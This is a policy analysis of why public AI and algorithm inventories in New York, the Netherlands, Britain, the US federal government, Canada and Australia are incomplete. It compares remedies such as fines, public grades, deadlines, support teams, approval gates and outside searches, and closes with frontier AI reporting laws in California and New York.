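Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost an employer far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the rule-of-thumb minimum. Most tools may perform that well, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those employers may have thought that breaking the law would cost them less than publishing.

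### How the city looked for violations

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants who get a rejection email seldom know whether an algorithm was involved. The department had received very few complaints when the state comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

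Even people who wanted to complain could have trouble doing so. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

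The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. City technology experts could have helped the department, but it had not consulted them.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the missed violations. The department took the 32 companies from lists of employers whose published audits researchers and civil liberties advocates had already found. Employers that published nothing could not be selected. The review therefore put more pressure on companies that had at least tried to comply, because they might have to defend their audits.

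Sources disagree about how much more the department could have done. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, write that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Both could be partly right if the department can search websites without a complaint but needs one to demand an employer's records.

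The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The department had done little to look for violations, so its lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

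That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive and gained money and staff since Sam Levine took over in early 2026. If Levine applies this approach to hiring algorithms, the chance of getting caught would rise while the fines stayed the same, so a jump in published audits would be good evidence that weak detection had been the main problem.

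### The European duty from 2027

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require public bodies to register their use of most kinds of high-risk AI in an EU database before they start. The supplier has to register the system too. If it hasn't, the public body may not use the system, so part of the sanction is losing the tool, as in the United States.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. The duty to assess in advance how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights now starts in December 2027, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). The registration duty also depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so it will probably take effect in practice at the same time.

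Whether a public body can be fined will depend on the country, because the 2024 act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public authorities. In August 2025 the Dutch government was still preparing its implementing law, and the regulators had not yet worked out what their new duties would cost.

The new duty may add little to the Dutch register. It covers only high-risk AI, and the ministries say they have already registered all their high-risk systems. Most of the 90 impactful algorithms they still had to register at the end of 2025 fall outside the duty, and police and migration systems will go into the closed part of the EU database.

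The rights assessments may improve coverage more. Organizations will have to report on them to a regulator, and the Dutch data protection authority is urging them to start practicing now. Practicing would also help them find out which of their systems count as high-risk.

### Bigger fines or better detection?

The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a New York employer has a 1 percent chance of paying the full $547,500 for a year's violation, its expected penalty is $5,475. The city could raise that to $54,750 by making the fine ten times larger or by catching ten times as many violators.

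The two options look equal in this calculation, but better detection would probably achieve more. A larger fine gives employers a stronger reason to argue that their tool falls outside the law, without helping the city prove them wrong. If the city checks only employers that publish audits, a larger fine also puts those with imperfect audits at a greater disadvantage to those that publish nothing. The case for large fines is weaker still for public bodies, because taxpayers would pay them.

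Detecting a gap doesn't always get it filled, though. Agencies were slow to fill the gaps that GAO pointed out in 2023, but VA filled in its risk fields when it stood to lose its tools. So when auditors already know about a gap, such as a blank field, a real consequence can get an agency to fill it.

Nobody can be penalized for leaving a system off the list until someone discovers the omission. Requiring a zero return from everyone with nothing to list would make detection easier. Local Law 144 doesn't require one, so an employer that publishes nothing has made no claim that anyone can check. The Small Business Administration filed a zero return for 2022, which GAO was eventually able to show was wrong.

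## Do agencies have the staff and a reason to report?

Penalties can only work if an agency is able to fill its inventory. Officials often say they don't have the time, and this is partly true. But the people who write the entries also gain little from doing so, which may be just as important.

### The work behind one entry

Before a public body can publish an entry, its staff have to find the algorithm, decide whether it belongs in the register, describe it and check the description, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch housing ministry (Ministerie van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening, 2025). Someone then has to keep the entry up to date for as long as the algorithm is in use, as Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) noted in a presentation on setting up registers.

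Several people usually have to contribute to an inventory entry. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city where caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who can get welfare benefits. The employee in charge of Avola supplies the documents, and the staff responsible for algorithm governance publish and maintain the entry. The entry covers the data Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain, and it mentions two impact assessments.

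An inventory entry is fairly quick to write if the organization has already documented its assessment of the algorithm. If nobody has assessed it, the entry could take months, though the organization arguably should have done most of that work anyway.

Entries on sensitive systems need extra editing. Staff at the Dutch competition authority told NL Digital Government, a government website, that they describe some algorithms only in broad terms and reword details that could undermine the authority's supervision.

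There seems to be no published estimate of how many hours an entry takes. If writing and checking one took 40 hours, the 90 impactful algorithms that Dutch ministries still had to register at the end of 2025 would take 3,600 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time employees. That is very little for a national government. But the 40 hours are a guess and leave out the time needed to search for algorithms and carry out missing assessments.

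### Too few people, or other priorities?

The Dutch government has said for years that registering algorithms takes time and capacity. In a 2023 answer published by the Tweede Kamer, it said the work included finding algorithms and assigning responsibility for them, and had to be careful and produce an accessible result. In October 2024 an MP asked why only 5 percent of AI systems were in the register. State Secretary Szabó replied in January 2025, again citing time and capacity, but added that not every system has to be registered (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2025).

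The housing ministry was more specific, writing that many of the organizations that carry out policy are short of IT staff, whom they also need for other work, such as modernizing their systems. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) had used almost the same words in an earlier letter. The ministries probably copied a standard text, so the letters are weak evidence that either had measured its own shortage. The explanation is still plausible. Hiring clerks wouldn't solve the problem, because describing an algorithm takes someone who understands it, and that person may be busy keeping it running.

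In an internal memo to its minister, the health ministry warned that the register would increase the administrative burden and that it would have to cover the cost from its existing resources (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen*, 2025). It also objected to registering algorithms twice. The national public health institute had already published some of its algorithms on Covid and nitrogen, and the ministry wanted to refer to what was already published instead of describing them again.

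The complaint about double registration is fair and easy to resolve, but it can't explain why some algorithms aren't published anywhere. The problem could grow once agencies also have to register high-risk systems in the EU database. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) argues that making national registers compatible with that database could make reporting much easier.

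An agency's capacity to report also depends on its priorities. Dutch public bodies added far more entries in the month of the ministries' 2025 deadline than in the months after it, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs caught up on its risk fields around the April 2026 deadline. They probably didn't have many more staff then than a few months earlier or later, so they seem to have made time for the work when a deadline applied.

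### Do small agencies report less?

Large US agencies list far more AI use cases than small agencies do. The table shows the agencies that listed at least one use case for 2025, as Brookings grouped them.

| Size of agency | Agencies | Average uses, 2024 | Average uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

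The 11 small agencies listed 60 uses between them, about 2 percent of the inventory. Small agencies have fewer employees who could use AI, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean they lack the staff to report. The figures imply that large agencies listed at most about 14 uses per 1,000 employees and small agencies at least five, which narrows the gap from about fortyfold to less than threefold. Several departments employ well over 100,000 people, so small agencies may even list more uses per employee.

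Brookings attributes some of the difference to the agencies' missions. A small commission that issues a few rulings a year has less use for AI than a department that runs hospitals. Brookings also suggests that small agencies may have less capacity to experiment with AI and learn about it. If so, they have less AI to report, so a short inventory could be complete.

These averages leave out agencies that list nothing, where a lack of staff is more likely to matter. No small agency reported a use case in 2023. Some of those that still report nothing may not use AI, and others may lack the staff to check.

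*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says that smaller organizations more often lag in being open about AI because they have limited capacity to manage new technology on top of using it. The report also rates progress on registration as insufficient, but the reason it gives there is that registration is barely compulsory, if at all, so the register contains only a selection of algorithms. The two explanations are compatible, since an organization with few staff will probably do its compulsory work first.

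The type of organization seems to matter too. The table uses the Algorithm Register's figures for June 2026.

| Type of Dutch public body | Number | With entries |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces | 12 | 11 |
| Municipalities | 342 | 194 |
| Environmental services | 28 | 15 |
| Safety regions (fire and disaster response) | 25 | 6 |
| Regional health services | 25 | 2 |

More than half of Dutch municipalities have entries in the register, but hardly any regional health services do. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because many municipalities are small. The health services may use few algorithms that belong in the register, or municipalities may have registered some on their behalf. There may also have been no pressure on the health services to take part.

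### Cuts to the US workforce

The US government has lost some of the people best able to describe its AI. It advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but Brookings counted only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. Many AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year when the administration began cutting staff in early 2025, so they were still on probation and easier to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many had left.

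The effects go beyond AI specialists. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages an IT program at the Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about supervising AI, not listing it, but a department that can't spare people to check its AI's work will probably struggle to document it too.

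The federal inventory grew by about 70 percent in 2025 despite the cuts. The cuts may have hurt the quality of the entries more than their number, since listing a tool takes less expertise than explaining how an agency tested it. This is hard to confirm because many entries were already poor before the cuts.

When staff leave, an agency can also lose what they knew about its inventory. After departures at the Small Business Administration, nobody could explain why the 2024 list was not published. This can happen even at an agency with enough staff if only one or two people know about the inventory.

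### What does an official gain from an honest entry?

A staff shortage explains why entries are late, but not why an organization publishes one algorithm before another. Suppose an official runs an algorithm that selects people for fraud checks and knows it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Journalists could report on an honest entry, and lawyers could use it as evidence. If the official leaves the algorithm out, critics have to discover that it exists before they can challenge it.

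Agencies are sometimes criticized for missing entries. In December 2026 the Dutch benefits agency got bad press for not registering *Persoonlijk begeleiden*, its algorithm for finding parents who may need help, as Dagblad010 reported. But the national audit office had already examined and criticized that algorithm. An agency can't be criticized for failing to register an algorithm that no auditor or journalist has heard of.

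Checks on quality can also fall only on the organizations that publish, as with the Dutch auditors' review of 37 register entries.

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) offers the best evidence on how officials behave. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people from Dutch public organizations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, analyzed 33 policy documents, and found that public organizations disclose information selectively. An earlier presentation by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet also listed "gaming the system" under the review stage, when staff prepare an entry for publication.

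The register's contents are consistent with this. In June 2026 it had 41 high-risk systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 "other" algorithms, so more than half of the entries were in the category that government policy gives the lowest priority. Organizations may be choosing to publish their least controversial algorithms. They may also have many more algorithms in this category, or be more willing to publish them because they take less work.

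Auditors found that entries listed almost only advantages, according to Gemeente.nu. The officials who wrote them may have feared criticism, or they may have had only the project's original business case to work from.

Some officials see reasons to publish. The competition authority told NL Digital Government that openness is one of its core values. In another interview on the site, Amsterdam described registration as a starting point and said the real work was "the discussion about safeguards, risks, and responsibilities." These organizations may not be typical, since a government website is likely to choose enthusiastic ones to interview.

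Nieuwenhuizen also found that registration could have a disciplining effect. Peljto and colleagues explain that it makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen therefore called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organizations, but not a meaningful tool for transparency. This benefit is a good reason to keep an inventory but a weaker reason to publish it, because an internal list could have much the same effect. The benefit also goes mostly to the organization and the public, while a few employees do the work.

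### Who reads the registers?

Officials might put more effort into entries if they expected many people to read them, but few citizens seem likely to. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) asked Pittsburgh-area residents whether they knew of any algorithms that the city or county used in public decisions. Only 8 percent said they did, and 25 percent were unsure. The survey did not ask about registers, but people who don't know that their government uses algorithms have little reason to look for a list of them.

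ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), commissioned by the Dutch government, studied the national register's potential users. Only four of its 43 interviews were with citizens, although the register's team had also talked to people in two libraries. Most interviewees found the register clear and reliable, but many couldn't find the page listing the algorithms without the researcher's help. Empty and poorly completed fields came first on the list of improvements needed. Some people doubted that the register was complete because they knew that an organization had done a data protection assessment that its entry didn't mention.

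Defenders of registers can reply that citizens don't have to read them, because auditors, journalists and campaigners can do so on their behalf. Nearly half of the Allegheny residents who had heard of a public algorithm named the news as one of their sources, so residents can benefit from a register they never visit if a reporter uses it. Bits of Freedom (2025) used the Dutch register, along with news reports and public documents, to study the ten largest municipalities. GAO seems to have picked most of the AI purchases it examined from public inventories. Other agencies could use the lists to find software worth sharing, but there is less evidence that they do.

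However, the expert readers Nieuwenhuizen interviewed, who came from watchdogs and oversight authorities, did not find the registers useful either. Peljto and colleagues report that only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. De Troya and colleagues note that Rotterdam's audit office concluded it was unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform. This can become a vicious circle, in which thin entries attract few readers and officials see little reason to improve them.

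More detail would help, but it would not expose every danger. De Troya and colleagues asked eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to map how the Avola welfare program worked and who controlled it. They identified dangers, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision, that no one could have found from the fairly detailed register entry alone.

Even a thin register entry is much more useful to expert readers than none, because it alerts them to a system they may want to investigate. They can then request its documents and interview the people who run it.

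## What has made inventories fuller?

Governments have tried many ways to fill their inventories, usually several at once and while their use of AI was growing. A longer inventory after a reform is therefore weak evidence that the reform worked. Britain's register is a useful first case because it stayed almost empty for more than two years and then filled quickly.

### Britain's transparency records

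The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use its form to describe an algorithmic tool, and the records go into a public repository. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, and tools that interact directly with the public, such as chatbots.

Few bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. The repository had seven records in February 2024, when the government announced that departments would have to use the standard, according to Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government*. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts, cites a National Audit Office survey in which 37 percent of 87 government bodies, or about 32, had already deployed AI by March 2024. Some of those bodies may have had only internal tools that the standard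 doesn't cover, but seven records can hardly have been enough for the rest.

| Date | Records | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 7 | The government announces the requirement |
| November 2024 | 9 | *The Guardian* reports on the lack of transparency |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 | Departments publish 14 records together |
| January 2025 | 33 | MPs question officials |
| May 2025 | 59 | Six weeks after the MPs' report |
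| April 2026 | 125 | After a deadline at the end of 2025 |

The announcement alone did little, since only two more records appeared over the next nine months. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the central team phased in the requirement from March 2024 and asked each organization to map its tools before writing any records (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

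When *The Guardian* asked about the lack of records, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. His department said more records would follow soon, and 14 came out within weeks. Officials could hardly have found, described and cleared 14 tools in that time, so most of the work must have started earlier. The newspaper's questions probably affected when the records came out more than whether anyone wrote them.

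The MPs' effect on the pace of publication is also hard to see. The repository gained 24 records in the roughly two months before their January hearing, about eight a month from then until May, and about six a month after that. But the MPs did get a deadline. They asked the department to report back on compliance, and in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) the government promised that, by the end of the year, it would publish records for every relevant tool departments had identified by March 2025. It kept that promise, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website.

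The promise left out the many public bodies attached to departments, as well as any tool a department had not found by March. The March list does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check the result against it. In February 2026 a minister told parliament that nobody centrally counts every AI tool in operation (*Government Departments*, 2026, a parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament). So although the number of records has risen almost fourteenfold since November 2024, the share of tools they cover is unknown.

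A ministerial answer of November 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), put the number of records at "over 36", although the repository had held 59 six months earlier. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service had described 36 recent records, 26 from central government and ten from local and devolved bodies, and someone may have mistaken that batch for the total.

Some of the records concern sensitive decisions. The December batch included a Home Office tool that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity, along with several chatbots and a pension calculator. A later record describes the supercomputer that forecasts the weather. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian center on automated decisions, thought the British register had improved only slightly and were still concerned about high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified (*Most Australian government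 agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*).

Most public bodies that aren't required to publish records, such as local councils, don't publish them. In mid-2026 the repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, let readers filter by 37 organizations, only nine of them local councils. The culture department was not among the 37, even though the rule applies to it. It may have no relevant tools, but readers can't tell because the repository has no entries for organizations with nothing to report.

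### Public grades for software inventories

American agencies had a similar problem with ordinary software. A 1998 presidential order required them to keep inventories of their software, to stop the government from using pirated programs. Sixteen years later, only two of the 24 largest agencies had comprehensive inventories of their software licenses, according to Nextgov's *Agencies Waste Hundreds of Millions on Software* (2014). GAO could not find out which software the government used most, because the agencies didn't know what they had.

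GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2014) found that most agencies also lacked adequate policies for managing licenses. None of the 24 agencies fully analyzed its license data, and 19 had done nothing to meet GAO's standard for training staff. GAO wanted OMB to issue a directive. According to GAO, OMB saw no need for one and still had no plans to write one when GAO followed up.

The pressure increased in 2016, when OMB issued a policy on software licensing after all and Congress passed the MEGABYTE Act, which required agencies to keep license inventories. In 2017 a House committee added software licensing to the public scorecard it uses to grade how agencies manage technology. An agency got an A if it had a comprehensive, regularly updated inventory and used it to make decisions, and an F if it had no such inventory. By 2020 all or nearly all of the 24 agencies had an A, and the committee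 dropped the category.

This is one of the largest improvements any government inventory has made, but it can't all be attributed to the scorecard, because the new policy and the new law came about a year earlier. Agencies also had a financial reason to cooperate. GAO reported that one agency had saved about $181 million in one year by combining its license agreements, and according to Nextgov, the Department of Homeland Security had found a way to save $125 million on Adobe products. An AI inventory can also reveal duplicate purchases, but an honest entry about a fraud detection algorithm won't save the agency any money.

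The good grades did not mean that agencies had their licenses under control. GAO returned to the subject in January 2024 and examined nine agencies chosen for the size of their IT budgets. They had not fully determined whether they were buying too many or too few of their five most widely used licenses, according to FedScoop's *Software license purchases need better agency tracking, GAO says*. GAO made 18 recommendations, telling the agencies to track their license use and compare their inventories with their purchases. Eight agencies agreed and one took no position.

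Agencies had still made progress. In 2014 GAO couldn't work out which software was most common, while in 2024 it could at least rank products using lists from all 24 agencies. But the agencies reported those figures themselves, and an agency could get an A for having and using an inventory even if it didn't regularly check it against purchases.

If Congress graded AI inventories in the same way, most agencies would probably soon have one that looked complete. A better grade would depend partly on a spot check. For example, auditors could pick ten contracts from each agency and see whether the AI in them was in its inventory. Congress should also keep grading inventories after every agency gets an A, since an AI inventory goes out of date faster than a list of licenses.

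### Clearer forms and instructions

The US AI inventories grew to about five times their 2023 length in two years. During that time, OMB twice clarified its instructions. It also began publishing the combined lists in one place, which made agencies' very different files easier to compare, according to FedScoop.

Inventories grew partly because the instructions improved, but AI use was also rising. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Those chatbots would have lengthened the inventories even if the forms had stayed the same.

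The clearest evidence comes from research projects, because the reporting rules for them changed more than the research did. As the swings at NASA and the Department of Energy showed, instructions can raise or lower a total by hundreds. A slightly awkward definition that stayed the same would help readers compare two years more than a new clarification every year would.

OMB could also ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, instead of whether it is a "principal basis" for the decision. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that this would be much easier to decide. The test would cover more systems, so agencies would have more risk questions to answer, but they would have less room to argue that a system didn't count.

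Britain rewrote its form in May 2025 after publishing more than 50 records. The new version has clearer prompts for each field and separates the data used to build a model from the data the model uses in operation. It is also better suited to ready-made products and general models that the public body didn't train. The Government Digital Service expected teams to need fewer rounds of correction.

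Records appeared slightly more slowly after the form changed than in the months before. The new form may still have helped, because departments may have dealt with their simplest tools first. But the slower pace gives no sign that the old form had been holding up many records. A better form is more likely to get empty fields filled in than to get missing systems listed.

### A date for every ministry

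In early 2025, the Dutch parliament asked each ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms. The burst of new entries in December, the month of the ministries' main deadline, suggests that setting a deadline gets the work done sooner. But the plans can't account for all of the increase, because ministers had agreed on the deadline for high-risk systems before parliament asked for the plans.

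The plans also made each ministry account for the bodies under it one by one, a benefit that may prove more useful. Some of those bodies had to state publicly that they had nothing to register. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) covers ten organizations. The government's economic forecasters reported no algorithms in any category and expected none in the coming years. The statistics office said it had no high-risk AI and no algorithms that directly affect people. The ministry's IT agency had found none so far, but promised a deeper search by the end of the year.

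These are zero returns in all but name, so an auditor can now test them.

The letter also shows how loosely ministries can treat such dates. In the letter, dated August 14, 2025, the competition authority still expected to publish another 10 to 20 algorithms "before the summer". It had published two of about 50, none of which it considered high-risk or impactful. The enterprise agency, which handles business subsidies, was due to finish reviewing its classifications by the end of June, also before the letter was sent. The ministry had apparently collected the answers months earlier and not updated them.

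A plan's quality also depends on the list it is based on. In 2025, at least 110 impactful algorithms dropped off the ministries' lists without being registered as impactful. If each ministry had published the names on its list along with its plan, parliament could have asked about the algorithms that disappeared.

### Teams that help write entries

Since 2023, a project group at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has been helping the organizations under the ministry fill the register. The work has five phases: getting the subject onto the agenda, taking stock, documenting, publishing and making registration routine. The group helps officials write in plain Dutch that someone with an intermediate command of the language can follow, and it holds an event twice a year to present new entries. The ministry also has the organizations' chief data and information officers discuss progress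 every quarter.

By July 2025 the organizations had 32 entries in the register. But 18 of these were voluntary, and more than half of the compulsory entries were still missing after two years of support.

That is slow, although the group was helping more than 40 organizations, and the ministry said that documenting an algorithm under the current rules took a lot of effort. It is also unclear how much the writing help mattered compared with the quarterly meetings. At those meetings, a chief data officer whose organization had published nothing would have to explain why to colleagues.

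The Dutch enterprise agency allows a better before-and-after comparison. It had published four algorithms in the register before it set up a taskforce to find more. The taskforce identified 38, and the agency published nine of them, including one high-risk AI system and four impactful algorithms. That brought its total to 13, though the minister's letter also gives the total as ten. The other 29 may not have belonged in the register, but the minister gave no breakdown.

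The taskforce probably helped most by searching for algorithms, rather than by writing the entries. At the time of the letter, the agency was still setting up a process to ensure that it also published new algorithms. Without one, its entries could soon be out of date, because the taskforce had looked only at algorithms in use up to the end of March.

### One owner for each algorithm

Gemeente.nu recommended to municipalities the example of the Dutch organization that assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately.

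There is a good argument for naming an owner. An entry goes out of date when somebody changes the algorithm, and the people who run the algorithm are the first to know. Naming an owner also settles whether the team that built the algorithm or the team that uses it should write the entry.

But the evidence is one organization's practice, with no published figures from before and after. Owners can also leave, as the people behind the US Small Business Administration's 2024 list did. Attaching the duty to a job rather than a person would be safer, as would checking once a year that every algorithm still has an owner. Neither step would provide an owner for an algorithm that nobody knows about.

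### No entry, no launch or no money

An approval gate requires the project team to complete the inventory entry before it can get something it wants. This gives officials who otherwise gain nothing from publishing a reason to do it, and they have to do it while the people who built or bought the system are still around.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards, such as outside review and more human involvement.

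Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by spring 2024, when Joanna Redden of Western University published a database of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and freedom of information requests. Many of these tools would have fallen outside the directive, which applied only to systems that help make administrative decisions about people or businesses and at first exempted older systems. Some were no longer in use. Comparing the two counts could therefore overstate how often departments broke the rule.

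The gap is still too large to be reassuring. The department that wants to launch a system also decides whether the directive applies, so if it wrongly decides that the directive doesn't, it can launch the system without an assessment. The US rule that agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks safeguards has the same weakness.

Britain checks compliance before it releases the money. Departments need central approval for digital spending above certain thresholds, and since 2025 the officials who review these requests have also checked whether those flagged as AI comply with the transparency standard. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament that the team must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This design is better in one respect, because the people checking the request don't work for the team that wants the tool.

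Even so, a commitment is weaker than a published record, because once a team has the money, somebody has to remember to ask for the record. Small purchases and free tools don't need approval. Neither does an AI feature that a supplier adds to existing software, unless the contract requires the supplier to announce it and the buyer has to pay more. The gate also doesn't cover tools that departments already had.

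The rise to 125 records can't show how well the British spending check works, because the 2025 deadline covered tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The government could settle the question by publishing how many AI projects have passed the check and how many of those now have a record. In June 2025 HM Treasury said officials were working out how to verify what teams delivered after their spending was approved, which would help.

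### Searches by outsiders

All of these remedies rely on agencies to report what they use. An alternative is to search records kept for other purposes, such as contracts, budgets or software logs, and compare the results with the inventory.

Contracts are the easiest place to begin because governments often publish them. According to Computer Weekly, critics of the British standard pointed out that few bodies had used it even though the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. One system can involve several contracts, and some contracts pay for advice rather than software, but it was clearly hard to explain the gap between hundreds of contracts and nine records this way.

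An agency's IT department can use logs to find tools that never had a contract, because it can usually see which outside services the agency's computers connect to and which programs staff open. A list of connections would reveal a free transcription service, for example, but not an AI feature inside software the agency already runs. Logs would also show how heavily staff use a tool, much as GAO wanted agencies to track their software licenses. Budget requests are more useful for systems that an agency hasn't bought yet.

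A search can also give a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose an inventory lists 60 systems and an auditor's search of contracts finds 40, of which 20 are in the inventory. If the auditor's 40 are typical, the inventory has about half of all the agency's systems, and the true total is about 120. They probably aren't typical, because large contracts are easy for both the auditor and the agency to find and free tools are easy for both to miss. The real coverage is therefore likely to be below half.

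Auditors and researchers have found systems missing from inventories in most of the places they have searched, and the lists have sometimes grown afterward. California reported its first high-risk systems after CalMatters had named two of them, four large Dutch cities added entries after Bagchi found that they had hardly any, and Britain published its first large batch of records within weeks of *The Guardian*'s report.

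None of these cases is conclusive, because the lists might have grown anyway. The Dutch benefits agency is a clear counterexample. The national audit office criticized it, and a year and a half later it still hadn't registered its algorithm for finding parents who need help. But the same sequence occurred in three countries, which is better evidence than there is for most of the other remedies.

Outsiders can also track who has published. Australian agencies have to publish a statement on how they use AI, but ADM+S called the requirement "toothless in practice". Agencies face no penalty for ignoring it, and the government has no public central list of those that have complied. Researchers at the Australian National University have built a partial substitute, described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. Their software sorts agencies into those that have published, those that haven't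 yet and those that are exempt. It also saves each version of a statement and compares it with the last, so readers can see what has changed.

The tracker is cheap to run and gives Australia something like the American scorecard without parliament having to act first. Its makers warn that website changes can cause errors and that they sometimes have to judge which agencies are exempt. It also tracks statements rather than AI systems, so an agency counts as having published even if its statement is vague.

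The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grades | Bodies with no list | US license inventories went from two of 24 agencies to nearly all | Agencies can get an A without checking the list against purchases |
| A compulsory rule with press and parliamentary attention | Bodies that ignore the rule | UK records rose from 9 to 125 in 17 months | Departments identify the tools themselves |
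| Clearer forms and instructions | Inconsistent entries and empty fields | US lists grew after 2023, but so did AI use | Changes can shorten lists and make years hard to compare |
| Dated plans | Delay | Dutch entries peaked in the deadline month | Ministries can shrink the list behind the plan |
| Support teams | Entries that nobody has time to write | A Dutch agency went from 4 entries to 13 | A temporary team leaves later algorithms to others |
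| Named owners | Outdated entries and confusion over who registers | One Dutch organization's practice | No before-and-after figures |
| Approval gates | New systems that would otherwise go unlisted | Canada's produced few assessments, and Britain's is too new to judge | Old, free and cheap tools escape |
| Independent searches | Systems the agency missed or left out | Lists grew afterward in California and four Dutch cities | Each search is costly and soon out of date |

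## What does this mean for frontier AI reporting rules?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report to the state. The EU has similar rules. These rules mostly require developers to describe how they manage dangers and to report when something goes wrong, whereas inventory rules require agencies to list their AI systems. But both kinds of rule depend on the filer to reveal facts that outsiders can't easily see.

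### What developers have to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most duties apply only to large developers. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, these are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

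A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and it may not lie about the risks or about whether it follows its framework.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also summarize for Cal OES any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable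 schedule," according to the statute quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought its duties were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

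New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

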